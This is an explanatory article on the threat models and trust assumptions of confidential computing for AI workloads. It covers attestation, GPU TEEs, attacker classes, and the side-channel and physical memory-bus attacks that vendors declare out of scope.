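# Threat models and trust assumptions of confidential computing for AI workloads

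## What confidential computing does and the terms it uses

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a program run on someone else's machine without the machine's owner being able to read the program's data or tamper with its work. Cloud companies rent it out, mostly as virtual machines. Since 2024 it has also covered graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models.

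Confidential computing fills a gap left by ordinary encryption. Data can be in three states: at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use, meaning in memory while a processor works on it. Encryption is routine for the first two. But an ordinary program has to decrypt its data before it can compute with them, so an unencrypted copy stays in the machine's memory while the program runs, and whoever controls the machine can read it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that for a language model, the exposed material includes the user's prompt, the generated text, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its KV cache (intermediate results kept about the text so far).

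A hospital might want to summarise patient notes with a language model that belongs to a model company and runs on a cloud operator's GPU server. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* calls these three parties the data owner, the model owner and the service provider in AI inference, which means running a trained model on new input. The hospital does not want the operator to read the notes, and the model company does not want it to copy the weights. The chip maker NVIDIA describes current practice as a compromise between such interests, in which AI companies protect their weights by serving models from their own cloud, although customers would rather process their data in an environment they control.

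### The definition and its three properties

The usual definition of confidential computing comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. It defines the field as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region that the hardware isolates so that the rest of the machine should not be able to access the code and data inside it. The Consortium requires hardware because a breach in any layer of a computer can compromise the layers above it, which is a reason to base the protection in the lowest layer.

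"Attested" means that a remote party can check what the TEE is and what it runs before trusting it. Customers can easily skip this check, because moving an existing workload into a protected virtual machine protects its memory even if they never examine any evidence. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), this does not count as confidential computing, because nothing stops the data from reaching a misconfigured or compromised machine.

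A TEE, in the Consortium's terms, gives "a level of assurance" of three properties:

- Data confidentiality: unauthorized entities cannot view data in use within the TEE.
- Data integrity: they cannot add, remove or alter such data.
- Code integrity: they cannot add, remove or alter code executing in the TEE.

The Consortium's list of potentially unauthorized parties includes other applications on the machine, its operating system, its administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access. The 2026 paper, however, says that the protection does not extend to all physical attacks. Availability is not among the three properties, so an operator can switch the server off without violating any of them.

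A hospital that wants to keep data secret also needs code integrity, because privacy depends on which program receives the data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in their survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, with a user who sends a medical question to a language model over a private channel. If the program at the other end forwards every prompt to an insurance company, the question is no longer secret, even though no outsider has read the channel or the memory. The user needs attestation to learn which program will receive the data.

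### How the hardware sets a program apart

The host is the machine's own software outside the TEE: its firmware (the low-level code that starts and manages the hardware), its operating system and its hypervisor, which creates and schedules virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the host can read all the memory of every program it runs. A TEE prevents the host from reading the memory of programs inside it, but the host still controls nearly everything else.

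Confidential computing relies on memory encryption for much of its protection. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes three steps. The processor reads data from the memory chips and decrypts them with a key specific to the workload. The workload then computes on the decrypted data inside the TEE, and the processor encrypts the results again on their way back to memory. The keys stay in hardware, where no software can read them, even at the highest privilege level. Access checks accompany the encryption. Most products use encryption, though the Consortium's definition does not strictly require it.

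TEEs have two main designs. An enclave is a TEE that holds part of one process, so the developer must split the program into a trusted and an untrusted part. ANSSI and many others also use "enclave" loosely for any TEE. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Enclaves leave less code to review, but ANSSI notes that they require applications to be redesigned, slow down programs that move a lot of data, and lack GPU support. CVMs run existing software without changes, and the Consortium now calls them the most common form of TEE.

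Five product names recur in the literature. Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) creates enclaves. Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) creates CVMs and manages them through Intel-signed firmware called the TDX module. AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) encrypts each virtual machine under its own key and protects against a host that tampers with memory. Arm CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture) is Arm's design for CVMs, and the firmware that manages them is called the Realm Management Monitor. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends a CVM on an Intel or AMD processor to the GPU, so that the two chips exchange only encrypted data.

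The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break a system's security guarantee. On a normal cloud server, it includes the whole host. Confidential computing aims to remove the host from the TCB, leaving the processor, its firmware and everything inside the TEE. A threat model specifies which attackers, with which powers, a system is and is not meant to withstand. Reshetova and Bilbao describe in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* how the Linux kernel's threat model had to change. Kernel developers used to trust the hardware and firmware and guard against hostile programs and network attackers. When the kernel runs inside a CVM, they must also guard against a misbehaving host, which runs on the same machine and controls most of the kernel's interaction with the hardware.

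### One request from the hospital, step by step

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the steps in its reference design for serving a proprietary model on an operator's machines. Before anything runs, the model company builds and signs the software image that will serve the model. It also encrypts the weights and specifies the conditions under which a key service may release the decryption key. The operator stores the encrypted weights but cannot read them.

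To start the CVM, the host first checks that the processor's protections are active and puts the GPU into confidential mode, as NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* prescribes. It then creates the CVM and loads the firmware, bootloader and kernel. The host can read and change all of this startup code because a processor cannot begin by executing encrypted code, so the startup code should contain no secrets. Weights and any private code come later from encrypted storage.

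During launch, the hardware takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The host can know the hash because it supplied the input. It could also load a tampered kernel, but that would produce a different hash. Once the CVM is running, the host can see its private memory only as ciphertext. Some pages stay shared with the host so the guest can exchange data with the outside.

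By default, the GPU cannot access the CVM's memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU and the CVM establish a trusted connection. The NVIDIA driver inside the CVM opens a session with the GPU's firmware, and the two derive a shared key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. The GPU must also prove its identity, using a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at manufacture. The GPU will run programs for the CVM only after this check succeeds.

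Data then travel between the processor and the GPU through a bounce buffer, a region of shared memory that the host can read but that holds only ciphertext. Each message carries an authentication tag, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the message. Both ends also keep separate message counts, which they use in the encryption. If the host records a valid message and resends it later, the counts no longer match and the GPU or the driver rejects it.

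The key service checks the attestation, a signed report of the TEE's measurements and platform. It sends the CVM a nonce, a number used only once, and the CVM returns signed evidence about the processor, the GPU, the guest system and the workload. The key service verifies the signatures, compares the measurements with the expected values and checks that the evidence includes its nonce, which prevents an old report from being reused. It rejects the attestation if it finds unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a GPU in an unapproved state. These messages pass through the host, but the report contains only hashes, version numbers and hardware identifiers, not notes or weights. The host can block the exchange, but then the AI service never starts.

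If the evidence passes, the key service sends the weight key to the CVM over a secure channel. ANSSI explains that the attestation report can include a session key, so the sender knows that the attested TEE is at the other end. The CVM decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU through the encrypted path. During this step, the host only reads an encrypted file from disk and moves encrypted blocks, from which it can learn the size of the model file.

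The hospital can now send its notes over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that web browsers use. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component with access to unencrypted prompts, responses or the KV cache to be inside the attested boundary, so the connection must end there too. If the operator ran a load balancer outside the CVM that decrypted requests to route them, the notes would be readable there despite the CVM's other protections. When the connection ends inside the CVM, the host still schedules processor time and forwards packets. It can detect when a request arrived, the network address it came from and its size in bytes, but it cannot read the text.

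In NVIDIA's sequence, the key service checks the evidence before it releases the model company's key. The sequence lists no corresponding check by the hospital. A hospital that does not want to rely on the model company's word has to verify the attestation itself before it sends the first note.

The CVM encrypts the answer and sends it back through the host, which can observe the ciphertext's length and timing. Later requests skip the opening steps because attestation typically happens once, at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. This saves time but limits what the attestation report can prove about a server that has been running for weeks. When the operator shuts the CVM down, the software clears the GPU's state and the hardware destroys the temporary keys.

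### What the hardware supports in 2026

Large models need several GPUs at once, and confidential computing is no longer limited to a single GPU. Older accounts that give this limit describe NVIDIA's Hopper generation, whose confidential mode became generally available on the H100 in June 2024, as Allen and colleagues report. On Hopper, a CVM can have either one fully protected GPU or all eight GPUs of a server in a mode called Protected PCIe, which leaves traffic between the GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections unencrypted.

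The following generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink in hardware, but the software support arrived after the chips. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who gave a CVM eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear and was told that a coming release would support it. A later post confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked. By mid-2026 NVIDIA listed confidential computing across up to eight GPUs for its HGX B200 and HGX B300 servers. NVIDIA presents its rack-scale Vera Rubin NVL72, which Allen and colleagues still called upcoming in August 2026, as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

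For confidential containers (applications that each run in a small CVM), NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists these GPUs with AMD's Milan and Genoa processors under SEV-SNP and with Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids under TDX. These configurations require every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and belong to the same CVM, so the operator cannot split one server's GPUs between the hospital's model and another customer's.

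Confidential computing now slows inference only slightly if engineers configure the software with care. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs under Intel TDX. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its throughput. Unmodified serving software lost 30 to 40 percent, largely because it sends many small commands to the GPU and each one passes through an encrypted channel. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 percent. They measured only performance and assumed that the protection works. NVIDIA's own test of a 397-billion-parameter model on the B300 found losses between 1.0 and 7.5 percent, depending on the load and the length of the prompts, so its headline figure of 98 percent of normal performance is close to the best case.

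## Which attackers the hardware is meant to stop

Whether the hospital's notes are safe depends on what the attacker controls, what it wants and how much it can spend. Another customer on the same server and the server's administrator may both want the notes, but the customer controls only its own virtual machine, while the administrator controls the hypervisor. A state intelligence service may control neither the hypervisor nor a virtual machine on the server at first, but have the money to gain both.

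*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by their resources, using a five-class scale from the research organisation RAND. The first class is one person with several days and up to $1,000. The second is a single professional with several weeks and $10,000, and the third is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. The fourth is a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the resources of a state, and the fifth is a thousand people with years to work and $1 billion. Insiders are in the third class. They have far less money than a criminal syndicate, but they start with access, and defending against them takes a comparable investment.

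### How the processor keeps the host out

AMD built its protections in stages to defend against stronger attackers, as its white paper on SEV-SNP describes (AMD, 2020). The 2016 version encrypted only each virtual machine's memory. In 2017 AMD added encryption for the processor's registers, which hold the values in current use, because the hypervisor could read them whenever the virtual machine handed back control. Both versions assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning one that has bugs but does not itself attack, while SEV-SNP assumes a malicious one.

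A malicious hypervisor can do harm without reading anything. It can overwrite encrypted memory with junk or replace it with an older ciphertext. It can also map two of the guest's pages (4-kilobyte blocks of memory) to the same physical page, or change which physical page a guest page maps to.

SEV-SNP counters these attacks with an ownership table, the Reverse Map Table. Each page has an entry that records its owner and the guest address where it belongs. The processor checks the table on writes and refuses any that don't come from the owner. It skips the check when the hypervisor reads, since the hypervisor sees only ciphertext. Page validation adds protection against swapped pages. When the hypervisor assigns a page to a guest, the hardware marks the page as unvalidated, and only the guest can change that mark. A substituted page therefore arrives unvalidated, and the guest cannot use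 it as private memory. As long as the table is intact, the guest should always read the value it last wrote or get an error. *RMPocalypse* (2025) presents an attack on the table that works on every AMD processor generation with SEV-SNP.

Network cards and disks normally read memory without going through the processor, so the hardware bars them from the CVM's private memory. Like the GPU, they exchange encrypted data with the guest through a shared buffer. But the GPU must also hold the unencrypted model in its own memory. NVIDIA publishes no full specification of how the H100 protects that memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip. The GPU sets aside a protected memory region, and a firewall blocks access to some of its control registers. In NVIDIA's threat model,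 the attacker can tamper with the link to the processor, load different firmware onto the GPU or move the GPU from one CVM to another.

### What changes for the Linux kernel

These mechanisms protect memory and registers, but not the input that the kernel inside the CVM receives from the host. With the host as an added attacker, Reshetova and Bilbao give the kernel two objectives. It must keep the guest's private memory and registers confidential and intact. It must also stop the host from using its legitimate power to create, pause and destroy the guest as a way into the guest's kernel.

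They list four threats:

- The host changes the guest's firmware, kernel or startup parameters.
- It reads, alters or replays data on their way between the guest and a device.
- It sends malformed input that the kernel cannot handle safely.
- It sends well-formed input with a harmful value, such as a false time or predictable "random" numbers.

A conventional driver can trust the device it controls, but in a CVM the same driver has to treat the device's replies as untrusted, like data from an unknown machine on the network. Reshetova and Bilbao do not assume that the operator is dishonest. Removing the host's code from the TCB is useful even when everyone behaves well, because the host runs a lot of code and any of it could contain a flaw.

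### Six attackers and the hospital's notes

The table applies the mechanisms to the hospital's case. A side channel leaks information through timing, memory access, power use or traffic instead of through the program's output.

| Attacker | Without a TEE | What blocks it | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | Break out of its virtual machine and read the notes | Memory encryption, page-ownership checks | Use side channels |
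| Outsider who has taken over the hypervisor | Read or change notes, answers and weights | Memory and register encryption, page-ownership checks, blocked device access | Watch access patterns, send false input, stop the service |
| Rogue administrator | The same, and alter the software before launch | The same, plus attestation | The same, and exploit startup code that nobody checks |
| Operator as a company | The same on every server, and open the machines | The same, for software attacks only | Attack its own hardware |
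| Person with physical access | Copy memory chips or tap the memory bus | Memory encryption, against copied chips | Manipulate the bus while the server runs |
| Manufacturer, or a state that compels it | Build in a weakness | Nothing | Forge attestation with copied keys |

The hardware is a second line of defence against a co-tenant. Ordinary virtual machines already separate customers, and ANSSI considers that separation adequate in principle, but it still recommends confidential virtual machines because they make side channels and escapes harder to exploit.

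The hardware makes the largest difference against an attacker who controls the hypervisor, because it forces that attacker to rely on indirect evidence. AMD's security bulletin *TDXRay* describes a research tool that lets a host trace the memory access patterns of Intel TDX machines. AMD considers such techniques already known and outside the SEV-SNP threat model.

A rogue administrator has the same control over the software but needs no exploit to get it, and risks losing a job and possibly going to prison. ANSSI calls confidential computing the only hardware-based protection on the market against this attacker. But ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud provider let customers verify every step of a CVM's startup, which could let an administrator insert code unnoticed.

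It is harder to say whether the operator as a company should count as an attacker. It employs the administrator and owns the building, so it can send a technician to the server, but the hospital relies on the company having reasons not to attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) counts the provider's data centre as part of the TCB, on the grounds that providers would risk their reputation by attacking their own machines. Allen and colleagues also write that customers must trust cloud providers to guard the hardware. *Attestable Audit* (2026) concludes from this that the host should be a neutral party with no incentive to attack either side. A cloud company that sells its own language models would be a doubtful choice to hold a competitor's weights.

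In 2020, AMD left attacks on the running memory bus out of scope because they were complex and needed considerable resources. The equipment has since become cheap. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, reports that its researchers extracted data with a module costing less than 50 euros. The attacker also does not always have to enter the operator's building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who extracts an attestation key from their own machine and passes that machine off as a trusted organisation's. If the model company's key service accepted the forged report, it would send the weight key to the attacker.

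The manufacturer can do the same without any equipment if it keeps copies of the keys it puts in its chips. No mechanism in the table constrains the manufacturer, because they all rely on its hardware.

### How ANSSI and MITRE classify attackers

ANSSI distinguishes four attackers: another tenant, a malicious administrator, a physical attacker, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The last type includes anyone powerful enough to coerce suppliers. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft the American non-profit published for public review in July, lists six: the system operator, a neighbour on the same machine, an insider at the customer, an external network attacker, a state-backed group that targets industrial plants, and a compromised or coerced verification service.

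The two classifications differ most in how they treat the operator. ANSSI gives a malicious cloud provider as its example of a physical attacker. Since chip makers exclude physical attacks, ANSSI concludes that users who fear their provider should not rely on confidential computing and should switch to a provider they trust or use their own guarded hardware. MITRE defines the "system operator" as a malicious employee or an intruder with privileged access, and leaves physical attacks to the provider's own security controls. Users who follow MITRE's classification therefore don't have to trust the provider's hypervisor, but they do have to trust the provider to secure the servers physically. This can work if the threat is one dishonest employee, but it doesn't protect the hospital from a physical attack approved by the provider's management.

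ANSSI and MITRE also treat the manufacturer differently. ANSSI counts it as a possible attacker, although it notes that the technology offers no defence against it. MITRE assumes that the chips work as specified and that their signing keys are safe, but it distrusts the online services that chip makers and cloud providers run to check attestation evidence, because such a service could approve the wrong machine. A customer can avoid this risk by accepting only evidence that it can trace to the chip. The model company's key service should therefore not release the weights merely because the operator's own verifier approves.

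None of ANSSI's attacker types corresponds to MITRE's customer insider. An employee of the model company with permission to deploy software could load an altered operating system into the CVM. The processor would measure it correctly, and the check would pass if the same employee had also set the expected values. MITRE proposes comparing the operating system with reference values that come from the operating system vendor and that the customer's staff cannot override. MITRE has not yet tested its remedies on a working implementation.

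### When an attack is worth its cost

The Confidential Computing Consortium's stated goal is to limit the operator's access enough that attacking through it is no longer "economically or logically viable". The Consortium does not promise that attacks are impossible, and it concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh costs differently.

Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025), in *TEE-BFT*, turn this economic idea into a formula. They model several cloud providers that jointly guard a secret for a blockchain system, and they assume that anyone with physical access can extract what a TEE holds. Only incentives then deter an attack. Suppose K providers must collude to win a prize R, which they share equally. The chance of detection is p, and each provider loses F if caught. Colluding pays when

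(1 − p) × R / K > p × F.

The calculation uses $135 billion for F, equal to a 7.5 percent fall in the share value of a $1.8 trillion company. It sets p at 0.15, based on estimates of how often authorities catch price-fixing cartels. If three providers collude and can extract 6 percent of the total value before someone notices, the system could safely protect about $1.19 trillion.

The hospital has one operator, so K is 1, and the same figures give a break-even prize of about $24 billion, or about $7 billion if the chance of detection is only 5 percent. No hospital's notes are worth that much, so a very large cloud company has no financial reason to steal them. The inputs are the weak point of this estimate. Cartel detection rates are a poor guide to how often anyone would notice a tap on a memory bus, although Shamis and colleagues argue that physical traces could make detection more likely.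 F is this large only for a giant company. A small hosting firm has much less to lose, and an employee who sells data does not bear the employer's losses.

The notes are worth little to an outside criminal, and the Consortium's goal looks realistic against one. Taking over the hypervisor is no longer enough, and a 50-euro device is of little use without a way into the data centre. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed passwords, configuration mistakes and social engineering as feasible even for the lowest class of attacker. They were judging the theft of AI research secrets, but the same methods work on hospital staff. A thief would probably try these easier methods first. That is enough to meet the Consortium's goal, which covers only attacks through the operator's machine.

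Frontier model weights may be valuable enough to justify an expensive attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models have long since exceeded both figures. Training cost is only a rough measure of what weights are worth to a thief, but whoever steals them avoids that expense and can run the model without its owner's restrictions. An operation in RAND's fourth class has a budget of $10 million, far less than either model cost to train. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year.

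The formula's assumptions also fail when the attacker is a state. RAND warns against judging security by the full price of an attack, because states develop tools once and use them many times, so each further attack costs them much less. A foreign intelligence service has no share price to lose and little reason to fear prosecution, so F approaches zero and almost any prize justifies an attack. A state with legal power over the operator or the chip maker may not have to break the hardware. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief, and expects companies to have a significantly harder time where intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

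Confidential computing can therefore only be one layer of defense against states. RAND includes it at the fourth of its five security levels, which aims to stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers but not their top-priority ones. The same level calls for isolated storage of the weights, stronger physical security and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. Because a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, such a limit would slow their theft even if the TEE failed.

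## What the vendors declare out of scope

Vendors use their threat models to decide which attacks they will mitigate. In September 2025, researchers reported that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could potentially read and alter the memory of SEV-SNP guests. AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because the attack was outside its published threat model.

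### The exclusions side by side

The table below compares the vendors' own documents. Intel set out the aims of TDX in a white paper, and Intel (2026) describes the memory protection that SGX and TDX share. SGX matters less for new servers because Intel's coming Diamond Rapids platform will be the last Xeon generation to support it, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026). AMD's bulletins still refer to its 2020 SEV-SNP white paper.

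For Arm, the table uses the threat model in the TF-RMM contributors' *Realm Management Monitor* (2026), the manual for the open-source version of that firmware. This threat model covers only the firmware, and the contributors leave hardware threats to an analysis they have not yet published. The last column comes from NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for serving a proprietary model on someone else's machines.

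"Not stated" means that the vendor's discussion of threats in these documents does not cover that threat, so the product may or may not protect against it.

| Threat | Intel SGX and TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm RMM | NVIDIA reference architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service against the guest | Out of scope for TDX; not stated for SGX | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Side channels | Cache timing left to developers | Mostly out of scope; optional defence against some | In scope for the firmware's own secrets; not stated for guest programs | Out of scope |
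| Memory-bus attacks | Interposers out of scope | Out of scope while the guest runs | Out of scope | Out of scope, with all physical attacks |
| Invasive chip attacks | Not stated | Out of scope, with all physical attacks | Out of scope | Out of scope, with all physical attacks |
| Memory replay | Blocked for software, not for physical attackers | Blocked for software; out of scope for physical attackers | Not stated | Not stated |
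| Supply chain | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Flawed guest code | Guest trusted under TDX; not stated for SGX | Guest trusted | Not stated | Out of scope |

An interposer is a device placed between the processor and a memory module that observes or alters the traffic between them. "Guest trusted" means that security depends on the guest's code being sound, so the vendor doesn't promise protection against flaws in that code. AMD makes the virtual machine responsible for protecting itself and its interfaces. The TF-RMM contributors treat guest code as a possible attacker, but only against the firmware.

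Even specialists can disagree with the vendors about what a product covers. In *Confidential Computing*, Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues compiled a similar table from the vendors' documentation. They marked replay protection in TDX as not specified, although Intel states in its white paper that TDX does not protect against physical replay. They also gave SEV a cross for cold memory extraction, in which an attacker removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, although AMD lists that attack among those it can block.

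The vendors exclude some of these protections because the design makes them impossible, and others because they would cost too much to build. They leave the rest to the software developer.

### Why no vendor promises availability

AMD excludes availability because the hypervisor keeps control of resources and scheduling, according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*. A CVM runs only when the host gives it processor time, and it can use only the memory the host assigns it. The host controls allocation because the operator has to share its machines among many customers.

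AMD guarantees the host's availability but not the guest's. The hypervisor can always regain control of the processor, for example through a timer interrupt, and can end a guest without its consent. The guest has no guaranteed minimum running time. AMD could hardly promise both, since a malicious customer with guaranteed processor time could occupy a server and prevent the operator from reclaiming it. The TF-RMM contributors also exclude the availability of guests, but they treat a guest that crashes the whole system as a threat. They say the mechanism that would return control to the rest of the machine after a fatal error is still unfinished.

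NVIDIA counts the operator as trusted for availability because, as it notes, the operator can power off the machine, block its network or refuse to launch the virtual machine. Better encryption would not prevent the operator from doing any of these.

Integrity protection gives the host another way to stop a guest. Under TDX, the hardware does not check who owns a block of memory when the host overwrites the whole block. It detects the damage when the guest next reads the block, and TDX then shuts down that guest while others keep running. The host therefore can still crash the server processing the hospital's notes, even though it cannot secretly alter them.

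An AI service therefore has to get its reliability from somewhere else. A second CVM at the same operator helps if a machine fails, but not if the operator withholds service. To guard against that, the model company needs a second operator, and its key service must be ready to release the weights there. After a restart, the new CVM has to pass attestation and load the weights before it can answer requests, and the KV cache of every unfinished request is lost.

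The operator can also slow only the hospital's traffic. The hospital can measure response times and set limits on them in its contract, but the hardware will not enforce those limits.

Outages can also endanger confidentiality if the hospital's software handles them badly. If the software switches to an ordinary server whenever the protected one fails to answer, the operator could obtain the notes by turning the protected server off. The software should stop and report an error instead.

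Confidential computing also cannot protect against the chip's own manufacturer, because every check relies on that manufacturer's hardware. The four vendors' documents do not discuss this case, but the Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis explicitly places attacks during chip manufacture, and during the creation or insertion of keys, out of scope. It keeps cruder changes, such as an added debugging port, in scope. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect a meaningful change made during shipping. This helps against someone who intercepts the delivery, but not against a weakness already present when the chip left the factory.

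### Risks passed to the developer

Vendors could reduce many side channels in hardware, but they mostly ask programmers to avoid them. For example, in its bulletin of 12 May 2026 on TDXRay, the tool that traces a guest's memory accesses, AMD classed all the side channels in the paper as "already known, documented, and out-of-scope". It found no new vulnerability in its products but listed four series of EPYC server processors as affected. It advised developers to use constant-time algorithms and, where appropriate, to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD gave much the same answer to *SNPeek* (2026), which presents a toolkit for measuring leaks from SEV-SNP guests, and to *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, which covers leaks through the features that divide cache and memory bandwidth among programs.

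A constant-time algorithm performs the same steps whatever the secret is. The Consortium illustrates this with elliptic-curve cryptography, which multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number. A simple program works through the number bit by bit, doubling for each 0 and doubling then adding for each 1. An attacker who can measure the processor's power use can read off the bits, and even the total running time narrows the search. If the programmer inserts a dummy addition for each 0, both cases look alike.

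This advice suits a cryptographic library, which is small and has specialist maintainers. A language model server has far more code, and some of its memory accesses necessarily depend on the secret text. For example, the server turns a prompt into tokens, the numbers a model works with, by looking up pieces of the text in a table.

Bertani and colleagues describe Cipherfix, a tool that automatically modifies finished programs so that their writes to memory no longer reveal repeated values. In the worst case, the protected program ran 40 times slower.

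Another reason AMD gives for not blocking attempts to identify a guest's program is that the data are usually more sensitive than the code. For example, a database's contents matter more than its software version. This reasoning suits the hospital, which wants to keep its notes secret, but is less helpful to a model company that also wants to hide its model's design.

Vendors partly choose which protections to build and which to leave to developers, as AMD's and Intel's treatment of encrypted memory shows. On earlier AMD processors, the hypervisor can read a guest's ciphertext and watch how it changes. AMD left these reads possible and published techniques that guest software could use to limit what the ciphertext reveals. Intel's TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read private memory, so the host never sees the ciphertext. AMD has since added Ciphertext Hiding to its Zen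 5 processors, along with protection for the performance counters that also leaked information. AMD still calls the techniques in the *SNPeek* study out of scope, even though its newer hardware addresses some of them.

Vendors also leave the risk of flawed guest code to the adopter. NVIDIA says its architecture does not protect against vulnerable inference code, an application that logs what users send, or a malicious guest image from the model provider. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) stressed in a newsletter that flaws in the workload, the guest kernel and the firmware remain part of the adopter's security model.

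The model company develops the code, so the hospital cannot repair it and may not be allowed to read it. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree beforehand on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules. It says they may still want a source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build where code handles customers' data. A reproducible build lets others confirm that a given source code produces the program that is running.

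### What it would take to stop physical attacks

In its 2026 paper, Intel claims that its memory protection provides confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against software attackers. It claims only partial confidentiality and no replay protection against physical attackers. Logical Integrity, the simpler mode, provides no integrity protection against physical attacks, while Cryptographic Integrity, the stronger mode, provides some.

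Confidentiality is only partial because the encryption is deterministic. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and the same content at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who sees the memory only once, for instance by removing the chips from a server, learns little from this, but someone who watches the bus for longer can see which ciphertexts recur and build a dictionary matching them to their contents. The method works best on blocks that can hold only a few different values. Bertani and colleagues explain that AMD's encryption also maps each value to a single ciphertext at a given address.

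Adding a fresh random value to every write would make the dictionary much less useful. Intel leaves this to software and notes that the values would need extra storage.

Replay is harder to stop. In its stronger mode, TDX stores a 28-bit authentication code for each 64-byte line of memory. If an attacker changes the line, the code no longer matches. But if the attacker puts back an old line together with its old code, the two match and the processor accepts them. To detect this, the processor would need a record of the latest version of every line, stored where the attacker could not replace it. For a server with a terabyte of memory, that means tracking about 16 billion lines.

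AMD and the TF-RMM contributors justify excluding physical attacks on the grounds that they are difficult to carry out. AMD's argument, made in 2020, is much weaker now that interposers are cheap. The TF-RMM contributors consider physical attacks unlikely on servers, compared with small connected devices that anyone can pick up. That is reasonable only if the customer trusts whoever guards the data center.

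### The conflict over bus monitoring

In its 2022 analysis, the Consortium puts more physical attacks in scope than its members' products cover. It includes "basic physical attacks", such as cold extraction of memory, monitoring of buses and caches, and plugging attack devices into existing ports. It excludes sophisticated attacks, such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope, which typically need long-term or invasive access.

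Intel and AMD agree with the Consortium about cold extraction, which both say they defend against, but disagree with it about attacks on the memory bus. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer to read traffic on current DDR5 server memory. Intel wrote in its response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that the work did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

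An interposer attack appears to count as basic under the Consortium's criteria, because it monitors a bus and doesn't require opening a chip. Battering RAM, an interposer attack on the older DDR4 memory, requires only brief access to the machine, its researchers told SecurityWeek.

The Consortium's analysis gives the vendors a partial defence. It allows for "grey areas", such as integrity, rollback and replay, that some vendors may include and others exclude. An interposer that alters or replays memory falls into these areas. But TEE.fail only reads memory, so it attacks confidentiality, and the analysis puts bus monitoring in scope without that reservation.

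Intel's descriptions are also inconsistent. Its TDX white paper claims some defence against attacks on memory interfaces, including the capture of memory contents. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists protection against "simple" physical attacks such as memory probing as a TDX objective. The 2026 paper largely resolves the conflict by limiting the claim to attackers who see the ciphertext only once. But a customer who read only the earlier descriptions could easily expect protection from an interposer.

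The Consortium has not yet published a new analysis that settles the matter. It reported in its newsletter covering May 2026 that it was refreshing the 2022 paper before a June conference and had discussed threat models for public clouds, but its August and October newsletters do not announce a replacement. Its 2026 paper on the three degrees of confidential computing, with its caveat about physical attacks, is closer to the vendors' position. Until a new analysis appears, the hospital should go by the vendors' statements, since the vendors decide what to fix.

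### When an exclusion hides a weakness

Some critics regard the exclusion of physical attacks as an evasion. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves should guard against. The vendors' technical papers never promised that protection, but the objection is consistent with the Consortium's inclusion of people with physical access among potentially unauthorized parties. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) adds that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks but do not say so prominently, and that many companies using TEEs publicly misstate the protection.

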